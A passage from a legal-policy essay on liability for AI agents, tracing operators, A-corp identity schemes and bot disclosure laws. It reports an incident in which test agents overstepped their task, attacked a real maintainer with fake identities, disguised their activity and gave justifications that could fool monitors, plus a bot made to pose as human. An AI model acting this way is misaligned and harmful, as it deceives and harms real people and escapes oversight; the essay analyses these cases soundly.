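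The statement also deals with causation. Slaughter and May reports that a developer or operator is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. Either could be liable for harm the system causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. A shop is therefore more likely to be liable if its support agent starts insulting customers unprompted than if the agent does so because a stranger tampered with its instructions.

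English law makes some stricter duties non-delegable, which means that the person who owes the duty remains responsible after giving the work to somebody else, as a hospital may for a patient's treatment. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version of the statement covers these duties more fully than the draft did. They could matter a good deal to victims, because an organisation that remains responsible when it hires a contractor should also remain responsible when it runs an agent.

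California's AB 316 bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, as Air Canada tried to do. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under its text, now *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also point to the fault of others, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

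The law therefore prevents an operator from blaming the machine but does not make the operator automatically liable. The injured person must still establish a claim, for example by proving that the operator did not take ordinary care. A defendant who cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and will probably rely on the same expert's testimony.

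### Defective products

Developers face a different kind of claim in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to sue the importer instead.

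The directive goes further than English law, under which strict liability probably applies only to AI inside physical products. It would help someone injured by a robot, and perhaps someone in whom a chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness. It does little for the widower who sends his savings to a false nurse, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. He would also have to show that the model was defective, though it may have worked as well for the fraudster as it does for honest users.

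Victims of harassment and fraud will therefore often have to base their claims on the operator's own fault. A case in which the operator published a detailed account of its mistakes shows how hard that fault can be to assess.

### An agent that took a real person for part of a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look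 harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, as was common practice in such tests. But its monitoring was not designed to watch the agents as they worked, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no solution existed within the rules. The institute admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment.

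The agent had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated whether this mistake explained the attack. The model continues a long task from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not reach anybody, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

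After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, may have attacked less often partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety test. The results are therefore not a precise guide to how the models would behave outside a simulation, but the original attack took place on the real internet.

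Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The maintainer was human, and Järviniemi and colleagues call the inference invalid because a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Almost any programmer's project will soon contain one.

### Whose knowledge counts

If a person had made those fake accounts, a court would ask what he believed about the maintainer. Nobody would believe he thought she was simulated if his own file contained sixteen notes that she was real. The law does not recognise an AI agent as having a state of mind, so the agent's conclusion that the maintainer was simulated cannot excuse anybody, and its correct answers under questioning do not make anybody guilty. The court has to ask what the people running the agent knew.

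The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute discovered it on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute says its staff had not anticipated conduct this severe, so on that account they did not act with purpose or knowledge. Recklessness would depend on whether anyone had realised that the agents might attack outsiders and took that risk without good reason. Negligence would be easier to argue if the attack had hurt someone. An explicit prohibition takes little effort to write, and in the later experiment it reduced attacks from every sample to about one in eight. The institute would reply that before July it was not clear that a model with safety training needed such an instruction, but operators who have read its report will find that harder to argue.

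The same approach can determine whether an operator is liable for an agent's lies. In English law, carelessness is not enough for deceit, the civil wrong of deliberately or recklessly misleading somebody. Lavy and colleagues suggest that a person is liable in deceit for an AI system's statement only if they knew enough about what it might say and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about whether it was true. An operator who sets a sales agent a target and never reads its messages might be careless but not liable in deceit.

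Courts have begun to consider whose knowledge matters when software acts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whether a trading firm had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake when its software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew or believed from the time of writing the program until the trades. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do, but it suits AI agents poorly. Their developers do not write a rule for each situation, and the operator may know more about the task than anyone at the developer.

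If the law counts only what humans know, an operator can protect himself by not reading what his agent writes. The law could instead treat the operator as knowing everything in the agent's records, but that would be harsh on a small business whose agent produces thousands of pages a day. A duty to monitor seems better, because an operator who chose not to run an available automated check would then be at fault for that choice. Such checks can still miss misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that invented justifications like those Mythos 5 produced would probably have kept one of Anthropic's monitors from flagging misconduct in another incident.

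### Tracing an agent to its operator

All this assumes that the victim can find the operator. The maintainer in the AISI case saw a handful of accounts and had no obvious way to know that a British government body was behind them. The agent had also used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The operator became known because its own security staff noticed and it chose to tell people, which a fraudster would not have done.

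*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the problem of tying each act of an AI system to a human who can answer for it, which it calls the problem of "thin" identity. In its example, a homeowner lets an assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant launches 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, federal agents arrive because one of these systems has used a defence contractor's network. Several of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even if everyone involved was honest, each person has a reason to want their agents to be hard to trace.

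*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, was an early proposal for dealing with this. It suggested giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier. Anyone dealing with the system could use it to look up information, including whom to contact if the system malfunctioned. Aircraft registration numbers work similarly. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers most useful where agents move money or contact real people, which covers most of the frauds and harassment considered here.

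Companies have since built narrower schemes. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a company signs its agents' web requests so that websites can check which company sent them. OpenAI adopted such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced that October, uses similar signatures to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. A signature normally identifies the company that provides the agent. The victim may then need a court order to learn which customer gave the instructions, as she might with a telephone number.

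### Companies that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues think finding the human is necessary but not enough, because the human may be abroad or penniless, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. They also want a way to impose consequences on AI agents, just as courts punish a shop worker who goes on a killing spree and do not only ask whether the employer could have prevented it. This requires "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents by the goals they pursue. Fining one agent for what another did will not deter the second unless it cares about the first.

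The AISI incident shows why this is difficult. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute ran all of the agents, so this hardly matters for thin identity, but under thick identity somebody would have to decide whether they were one wrongdoer or several.

Their solution avoids having to count agents. It is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

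1. A person registers the company and discloses who owns it. A public registry records its number and a public key, which anyone can use to check the company's digital signature.
2. The owner gives the matching private key to an AI manager. Whatever the manager signs with this key is an act of the company.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, or tokens, to other agents. One may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
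4. A bank or shop dealing with an agent checks its token against the registry. If the agent tries to spend $500 on a $100 token, the transaction fails.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures from the token to the company and its owner. The company cannot plead that a subordinate agent exceeded its role, because the law recognises no actor below the company.

On this account, thick identity should emerge from the arrangement. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and a court can take both away from an A-corp. A manager therefore has a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their assets or lose them in lawsuits, and those that survive will behave as single agents with consistent aims.

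The AISI experiments give some reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and outside its task, and then carry it out. If a model's answers about harm do not reliably guide its actions during a long task, its answers about damages may not either. Poorly run companies could still fail, but only after somebody had been harmed, and an A-corp with few assets might not be able to pay for the harm.

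Fraudsters would not volunteer for the scheme, and Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because accident victims do not choose whom they deal with, deceptive agents can forge credentials, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents that act in public to carry A-corp credentials and require businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might be jointly liable for the harm. A lighter version would apply only in areas such as finance and healthcare.

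An agent that passes for a human could still avoid the credential check, because humans would not need A-corp credentials. Businesses that cannot tell agents from humans need the check most, but they would not know when to make it. They would have to ask every customer for either A-corp credentials or proof of being human, so the scheme probably depends on credentials for humans as well.

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections of their own.

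- A-corps treat software as if it had feelings and could fear punishment. They reply that they need only assume that agents act in ways that tend to bring about particular results, and that an agent without resources cannot do so.
- An AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to do harm, and an A-corp would help it become powerful. They reply that an agent that wants resources will look for them anyway, and that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop it.
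- AI-run companies might gradually take over the economy. They reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans will keep the vote.

The second reply is the least reassuring, because confiscation takes time and an agent could do its damage in an afternoon. The first reply is more convincing as a philosophical argument than as a prediction, for the reason the AISI experiments suggest.

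A-corps may also conflict with recent laws against AI personhood. Tennessee excluded machines from its definition of a person in 2026, but it already recognises companies that members can govern through software. An A-corp is arguably another such company, with human owners, but the legislators who passed the 2026 law might disagree.

Simpler identifiers would give most victims of fraud and harassment the main benefit, a name to sue. An A-corp adds control over what each agent may do, but it may reduce what victims can collect, because its owners would normally lose only what they had put into it. If an A-corp with $5,000 cheats a hundred people of $2,000 each, they recover two and a half cents on the dollar. Courts could make the owners pay the rest if they had underfunded the company, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability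 if experience showed a need for it, but for agents that deal with strangers, it would be safer to start with unlimited liability.

### Unforeseeable acts, open models and operators without money

In negligence law, usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. That partly answers the many people who would think it unfair to make an operator pay for something nobody could have predicted. No one at AISI needed to predict the fake accounts if they should have predicted that an agent with attack skills and open internet access might attack an outsider. Each published incident also makes the next one more foreseeable.

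Some harms will remain unforeseeable, and strict liability would make the operator pay for those too. Arbel and colleagues object that liability does not deter anyone who could not practicably have prevented the harm, but it can still affect whether the operator runs the agent at all. Suppose an agent earns its operator £10,000 a year and, despite every reasonable precaution, does £15,000 of damage to strangers. A negligence rule would let him keep the profit while the strangers bore the loss, whereas strict liability would lead him to switch the agent off because the damages would exceed his earnings. The argument is weaker for agents that mostly benefit other people, such as one that screens patients for disease, because the operator may switch off an agent worth keeping.

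Open-weight models raise a different difficulty because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download and run a copy. Arbel and colleagues give the example of users who removed most of the safeguards from a model OpenAI had released. The developer can't monitor such copies or switch them off, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

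There is reason to look first to the operator, who chose the model and decided to remove its safeguards or use a version without them. But operators can be hard to find. A criminal running an open model on his own computer need not sign anything, and no AI company holds a record of his conversations. He still needs telephone numbers, accounts and a way to receive money, so the firms that supply these may be the only ones that can trace him. Developers may also be at fault if it is obvious when they publish a model that people will use it mainly to defraud others. In that case, a court could start with the ordinary law of negligence.

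Finally, an operator may have no money. A teenager can run an agent that does more damage than he will earn in his life, and a judgment against him is worth very little. When cars became common, legislatures dealt with a similar problem by requiring drivers to carry liability insurance. They could require the same of anyone whose agents handle other people's money or contact strangers, and insurers would then have a reason to ask about instructions, monitoring and internet access before the agent ran. Criminals would not buy the insurance, so some victims would still have no insurer to claim against. Britain covers part of that gap on the roads through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured or untraced drivers with money raised from insurers. A similar fund for agents would compensate victims who never learn who harmed them, but careful operators would pay for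 harm caused by careless and dishonest ones.

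## The case for making machines say what they are

Insurance and compensation funds pay out only after somebody has lost money. A disclosure law, which requires people who use bots to say so, is meant to prevent the mistake that leads to the loss. Whoever runs a bot knows that it is a bot and can say so in one line of text, while the person at the other end has to guess. Property law in many places similarly requires a seller who knows that a house's cellar floods to tell the buyer, because the seller can do so easily and the buyer might not otherwise find out until it rains.

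### From a red flag to a statute

In 1865, the British parliament required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh (2015) proposed an equivalent for AI in *Turing's Red Flag*, arguing that designers should make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else and that the systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Walsh wanted this to apply even between machines, so that a person who sent a bot to buy a car could find out whether the dealer was a bot too. One precedent was a 2004 Californian law against displaying toy guns in public unless they were clear or brightly coloured, which was meant to stop police officers from mistaking them for real guns.

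*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already listed, among principles for robots, that their "machine nature should be transparent", and urged legislators to make such principles binding. Walsh admitted that the flag law had restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Parliament repealed it in 1896, and he thought society might also repeal a disclosure law once AI systems were common. So far, legislatures have instead passed most of their disclosure laws as bots became common.

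*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) begins with Duplex, which Google released in May 2018. Duplex phoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. It used the "ums" and pauses of a human caller, and a receptionist was unlikely to know it was software unless Google said so. The same year, California became the first American state to pass a bot disclosure law.

### What triggers the duty

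California's 2018 law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot online with the intent to mislead somebody about its artificial identity, but only if the person using the bot also means to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) observes that such facts may often be hard to prove. A company that gave its sales bot a woman's name and photograph could say that it wanted the bot to seem friendly, and that everything the bot said about the product was true.

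A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove intent and extended the duty to disclose beyond sales and votes. The bill's author agreed to limit it to bots that a reasonable person could take for a human (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Bots*, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill, but a Senate committee shelved it that August (LegiScan, *Bots*, 2025).

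Maine requires a business that uses a chatbot in trade to give clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think the chatbot was human, whatever the business intends (Maine Legislature, *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot*, 2025). The wording resembles a model law by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. The model law applies whether or not the bot misled or harmed anyone. The law firm DLA Piper reads Maine's law the same way, but the section does not state this, and a court may well ask for proof of a loss.

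California used a similar test in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are bots that meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose this and repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. A company with "AI" in its app's name would argue that the app could not mislead anyone, but a user six months into a romance with the chatbot may have stopped thinking about the name.

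Any test of this kind, like the law of mistake, protects people less as bots become more common, because a reasonable person will come to expect them. The federal rule against deceptive trade practices has the same weakness because, according to DLA Piper, it requires disclosure only where the bot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what the consumer does.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so when the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request". This spares people notices they do not want, but it helps only those who already suspect they are dealing with AI. People in licensed occupations must disclose the use of AI without being asked when it handles sensitive matters such as medical advice. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself as AI at the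 outset and throughout. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) describes a bill that postponed the automatic repeal of Utah's AI law from May 2025 to July 2027.

Several newer laws require a notice in every conversation, whatever the user believes. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI system, although California's law requires this for adults only if the chatbot could mislead them. Some states require one notice at the start, and others require repeated or permanent ones. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most cover only humanlike bots that sustain a relationship. Colorado,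 Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, but every state except Hawaii exempts bots used for business purposes.

The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) goes furthest. It requires operators to give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, which several other states require only for minors. The rule extends to any output that conflicts with the notice. That presumably includes a chatbot's complaint that it burned its hand while making dinner, and such talk is much of what companion apps sell.

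The European Union places the duty on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count AI agents among these systems and say that people must have the information by the first interaction. The guidelines, which are not binding, list fraud and impersonation among the risks that the duty should reduce. The article is narrower than Walsh's proposal in that it protects only humans. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, an explanation by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the duty applies only if the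 system communicates directly with a natural person.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but no extra time to start telling people that they are talking to AI.

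South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government announced that it would not fine anyone for at least the first year.

| Law and starting date | What triggers the duty | Who must comply | Public penalty | Can the injured person sue? |
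|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law (July 2019) | Intent to mislead for a sale or a vote | Anyone using the bot | None of its own | Not under this law; perhaps under unfair competition law |
| Maine (September 2025) | A reasonable consumer might take the bot for a human | Anyone using the bot in trade | As for other unfair trade practices | Only through the Unfair Trade Practices Act |
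| California SB 243 (January 2026) | A reasonable person would take the bot for a human, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Whoever offers the companion platform | None set in the law | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Utah (current version May 2025) | A clear question from the customer, or sensitive use in a licensed occupation | The business or the licensed professional | Up to $2,500 per violation | Not under this law, which preserves other remedies |
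| Washington (January 2027) | Every conversation, then every three hours | Whoever offers or controls access to the companion | As for other unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, for actual damages, which a court may increase |
| EU Article 50(1) (August 2026) | Every interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The Act gives no right to damages |

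The California Legislature's *2019 California Code* (2019) gives the starting date of the 2018 law, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives that of Maine's law, and FEDIL's *AI Act update* gives the European fines.

### An agent that asks for money

A 71-year-old woman joins an app that promises new friends. One of them, "Daniel", is an AI agent that talks to her every evening for 90 days. The company behind the app gave it a man's name, a photograph and a life story, and told it to raise as much money as it could from each user. Neither the app nor Daniel ever mentions AI, and it does not occur to her to ask. On the last evening, Daniel persuades her to send $6,000 to mend the roof of a house that does not exist.

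If she lives in California, the 2018 law probably does not help her. The company meant to mislead her about what Daniel was, but the law covers purchases and sales of goods or services, and a gift towards a roof is neither. If Daniel had sold her a "gold membership" by lying about what it included, the company would have broken the law. Even then, she could not sue under the 2018 law, though Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests that plaintiffs may try the state's unfair competition law.

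SB 243 does help her. The company offers a companion chatbot, a reasonable person would have taken Daniel for a man, and the company gave no notice. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) allows anyone injured as a result to claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define "violation", so she could get her $6,000 back if the 90 evenings without a notice count as one violation, or $90,000 if each evening counts separately. Oregon's new law uses the same formula and also leaves the term undefined, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes.

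In Utah, the company has not broken its duty to disclose, because she never asked. If she had typed "are you real?", the company could argue that her request was not clear, because people ask their human sweethearts the same thing. If the court disagreed, the state could seek fines and an order making the company give up the money and pay it to her. She cannot sue under the disclosure law itself. But if the company is charged under the state's other consumer protection laws, it cannot defend itself by saying that an AI system told the lies.

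If all this happened in Washington after 1 January 2027, the company would break the law on the first evening. Both she and the state's attorney general could sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Morgan Lewis notes that the law sets no fixed sum per violation, but a court could triple her $6,000, and the resulting $18,000 would be within the $25,000 cap reported in Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from soliciting gifts by presenting them as necessary to keep a relationship going. Daniel's appeal is close to what this rule covers, but the rule protects only minors.

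A breach may also help a claimant prove negligence. Many American courts treat breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness, or presume carelessness from it, if the legislature meant to protect people like her from the kind of harm she suffered. California courts presume it, while in Washington a breach is normally just evidence for the jury to weigh.

The company would reply that the legislatures were worried about other harms. Washington's findings mention emotional dependency, sexually explicit material and self-harm but not fraud, and much of SB 243 concerns suicide and children. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. She would also have to show that a notice would have stopped her from paying, which depends on whether notices change what people do. A breach would probably help her case more if Daniel had encouraged her to harm herself.

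### Humans behind a bot's label

These laws do little for a human who is mistaken for a bot. Walsh once wondered how a self-service checkout recognised different fruit and vegetables. He guessed that an algorithm sorted them by colour and shape, but a friend pointed to a screen behind him, where a human operator was doing it. None of the disclosure statutes compared here would require the shop to tell him that a human was doing the work.

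These statutes may even make the mistake more common. A business whose support chats pass between software and clerks has a good reason to label every chat as AI, because the statutes penalise leaving the label off a bot but set no penalty for leaving it on a human. A clerk who takes over a conversation halfway through is then labelled as a machine. If a customer torments her, the label is strong evidence for his defence that he mistook her for one.

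Legislatures could fix part of this with a simple requirement that businesses say when a human takes over. Walsh considers something similar for roads, where people might one day want human drivers to identify themselves because autonomous ones are safer. A takeover notice would protect the trainee and warn a customer who is about to confide in what she thinks is a machine. It would not help the woman who dismisses a stranger's death threats as bot spam, because the stranger is unlikely to disclose that he is human.

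### The free speech objection

The US First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. A disclosure law makes the person behind a bot say something they might prefer to leave out. American courts allow this fairly readily in commerce, where a state may require a business to disclose facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Lamo and Calo accept that a state could probably justify notices on sales bots and election campaign bots. They object to a law covering every bot in every setting, because each setting would need its own justification. One of their examples is @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts ideas for magical realist stories and may or may not be automated. Such works can depend on readers not knowing, and a label would spoil them.

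Enforcement raises a more serious problem. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician who is up for re-election. He suspects that the account is a bot and refers it to a prosecutor under a disclosure law. If a woman is writing the posts, she has no official way to prove that she is human without revealing her identity. A law that requires only a label could therefore give an offended official a way to identify his critics. Even if he would not win the case, a letter from the prosecutor might be enough to silence her. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1960, partly because persecuted groups have often had to criticise the authorities anonymously or not at all.

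In 2019, Lamo and Calo wrote that a person accused of being a bot might clear herself by holding a conversation, because chatbots were still poor at it. Chatbots have since improved, so this is no longer a reliable defense.

They also doubt that labels would prevent the harms legislators had in mind. A thousand labelled bots can still make a politician look popular or flood a discussion with abuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* also warns that poorly targeted labelling laws may suppress the speech of the people they are supposed to protect.

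The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the compelled-speech argument in its analysis of AB 410 by saying that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that the connection to any human's expression is weaker when generative AI chooses the words. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology might weaken that connection. A bot could also still discuss any subject as long as it disclosed that it was a bot.

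This is convincing for an agent such as Daniel, which talks for months without anyone reviewing its messages, but much less so for a bot that communicates what its maker planned to say. For example, a member of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed the bill, built a bot that announced whenever surveillance technology was on a local council's agenda. The bill's author agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight, which might have covered cases like this.

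The committee's reply does not address unmasking, and the best way to avoid that problem is to limit whom the law covers. Companies that sell companion apps, and most businesses with sales bots, have names and addresses, so ordering them to label their bots exposes no anonymous critic. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment on California's 2018 law, recommends expanding the law's commercial part so that the law does not appear to target political speech.

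If a legislature wanted to cover anonymous political accounts, it could borrow a safeguard from defamation cases. Before unmasking an anonymous speaker, many American courts require the plaintiff to notify the speaker and produce evidence for every part of the claim. The legislature could also let the speaker prove to a trusted third party that she is human without giving the prosecutor her name. Lamo and Calo discuss this possibility but note that a prosecutor would not have to accept the third party's word, so the law would need to require it. Without such protection, the case against a general duty on every account is strong, but it does not apply to the laws on shops and companion apps.

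### People who mean to deceive

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot". It hoped that notices from everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. But someone who sees a notice on every legitimate chatbot may instead conclude that an account without one must belong to a human. A dishonest operator would then gain more from staying silent as honest operators disclosed more reliably.

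Daniel could just as easily work for a fraudster abroad who uses an ordinary dating site. The companion laws of California and Washington apply to whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users. Read literally, that could include the fraudster, though a court might think the legislature had only apps in mind. The dating site does not run the bot, and California's 2018 law imposes no duty on platforms. The European Commission also says that platforms which merely pass on other people's content are not liable under Article 50, though it encourages them to preserve any marking. The fraudster is already risking prison, so a fine of $2,500 is unlikely to deter him.

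Duties on providers are more likely to reach him, though indirectly. If he rents a commercial agent in Europe, the provider should have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. But he can copy its messages into the dating site by hand and leave out the notice, or run an open-weight model that never gives one. If he runs his own model, he may count as the provider, although the Act's definition refers to systems that people put into service under their own name or trademark, and he is unlikely to use his. Commercial safeguards can also fail. The committee describes a 2024 test in which *WIRED* easily got a customer service bot from Bland AI to pose as a human, despite an instruction to disclose that it was AI.

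A disclosure law gives prosecutors another charge, which may be easier to prove than fraud. Under a reasonable-person test, they need to show only that the fraudster used a convincing bot without a notice, not that he lied about the roof. But they still have to find him and prove that Daniel was a bot. California's 2018 law covers only accounts where a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the posts, so it may not cover a fraudster who types every third message himself. If the fraudster had hired clerks to write all of Daniel's messages, he would not have broken a disclosure law, but the woman would still have lost $6,000.

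## The case for punishing false identity itself

The woman who lost $6,000 to "Daniel" may never learn whether software or hired clerks wrote his messages. If the wrong is the deception, this makes no difference. Someone lied to get her money, and a prosecutor who can prove that the house with the broken roof does not exist need not prove who or what wrote the messages. Supporters of this position would apply fraud law to lies that obtain money and impersonation law to lies about who is speaking, whether a person or a machine tells them.

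### When it matters that the other party is a machine

American prosecutors often charge online deception as wire fraud, a federal crime that covers fraud by telephone or over the internet. The maximum sentence is usually 20 years. Under the Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the defendant must intend to deceive and must devise a scheme to obtain money or property through false pretences. The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means important enough to affect the victim's decision. The scheme itself is the crime, so prosecutors can bring charges before anyone has paid.

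Stamatios Kousisis won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy his paint supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory, and he argued that the state had lost nothing. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the injury in such schemes is that victims spent their money in reliance on lies. A company whose bot poses as a person therefore cannot escape liability for fraud merely by showing that its goods were worth the price.

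A defendant could still argue that the lie was not material. Kousisis had not disputed materiality, so the Court left open which test applies. Under the traditional test, a falsehood is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the defendant knew or should have known that the person being lied to probably would. The government proposed a narrower test, under which the falsehood must go to the essence of the bargain.

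Suppose a bot called Susan sells genuine printer toner by telephone at a fair price, and pretends to be human. The human sellers in *United States v. Milheiser* (2024) told a worse lie. They pretended to be each customer's regular supplier and said that the price had gone up. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned their convictions because the jury could have convicted them for any lie that secured a sale, even one that did not concern the nature of the bargain. Susan's lie has even less to do with the toner. But if a buyer says that he never deals with machines, and the seller has programmed Susan to insist that she is a woman, the seller should know that this matters to the buyer, which could be enough on the traditional test.

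The answer changes if a customer pays $30 a month to talk to "a real man who will listen". The customer is then paying for human attention, so a company that supplies a bot has lied about the essence of the bargain, even if the conversation is good.

Daniel's appeal for the roof is an even easier case, since he lied about what the money was for. The case would be harder if he had never mentioned a roof and had asked for $6,000 because they were in love. If Daniel were human, a prosecutor would have to prove that he did not love her, and he could say that he did at the time. A company that invented Daniel to raise money could not use this defense because it knew that Daniel did not exist, so using a machine may make the fraud easier to prove.

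Lies that only bring people together are harder to punish as fraud. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Takhalov* (2016), club owners had hired women to pose as tourists and bring visiting businessmen in to drink. The court held that this lie alone was not wire fraud, because a man who received the drinks he ordered at the agreed price got what he paid for. It compared the women to a seller who pretends to be the buyer's long-lost cousin. A second jury nevertheless convicted one of the owners, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Isaac Feldman*. The case against the clubs also involved exorbitant prices.

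*Kousisis* rejected the view that fraud requires a financial loss and listed *Takhalov* among the decisions on the losing side. But the distinction between lies about the bargain and other lies is close to the government's own test of materiality, so it may survive in that form. A company that used flirtatious bots to send men to a shop selling decent wine would have a credible defence.

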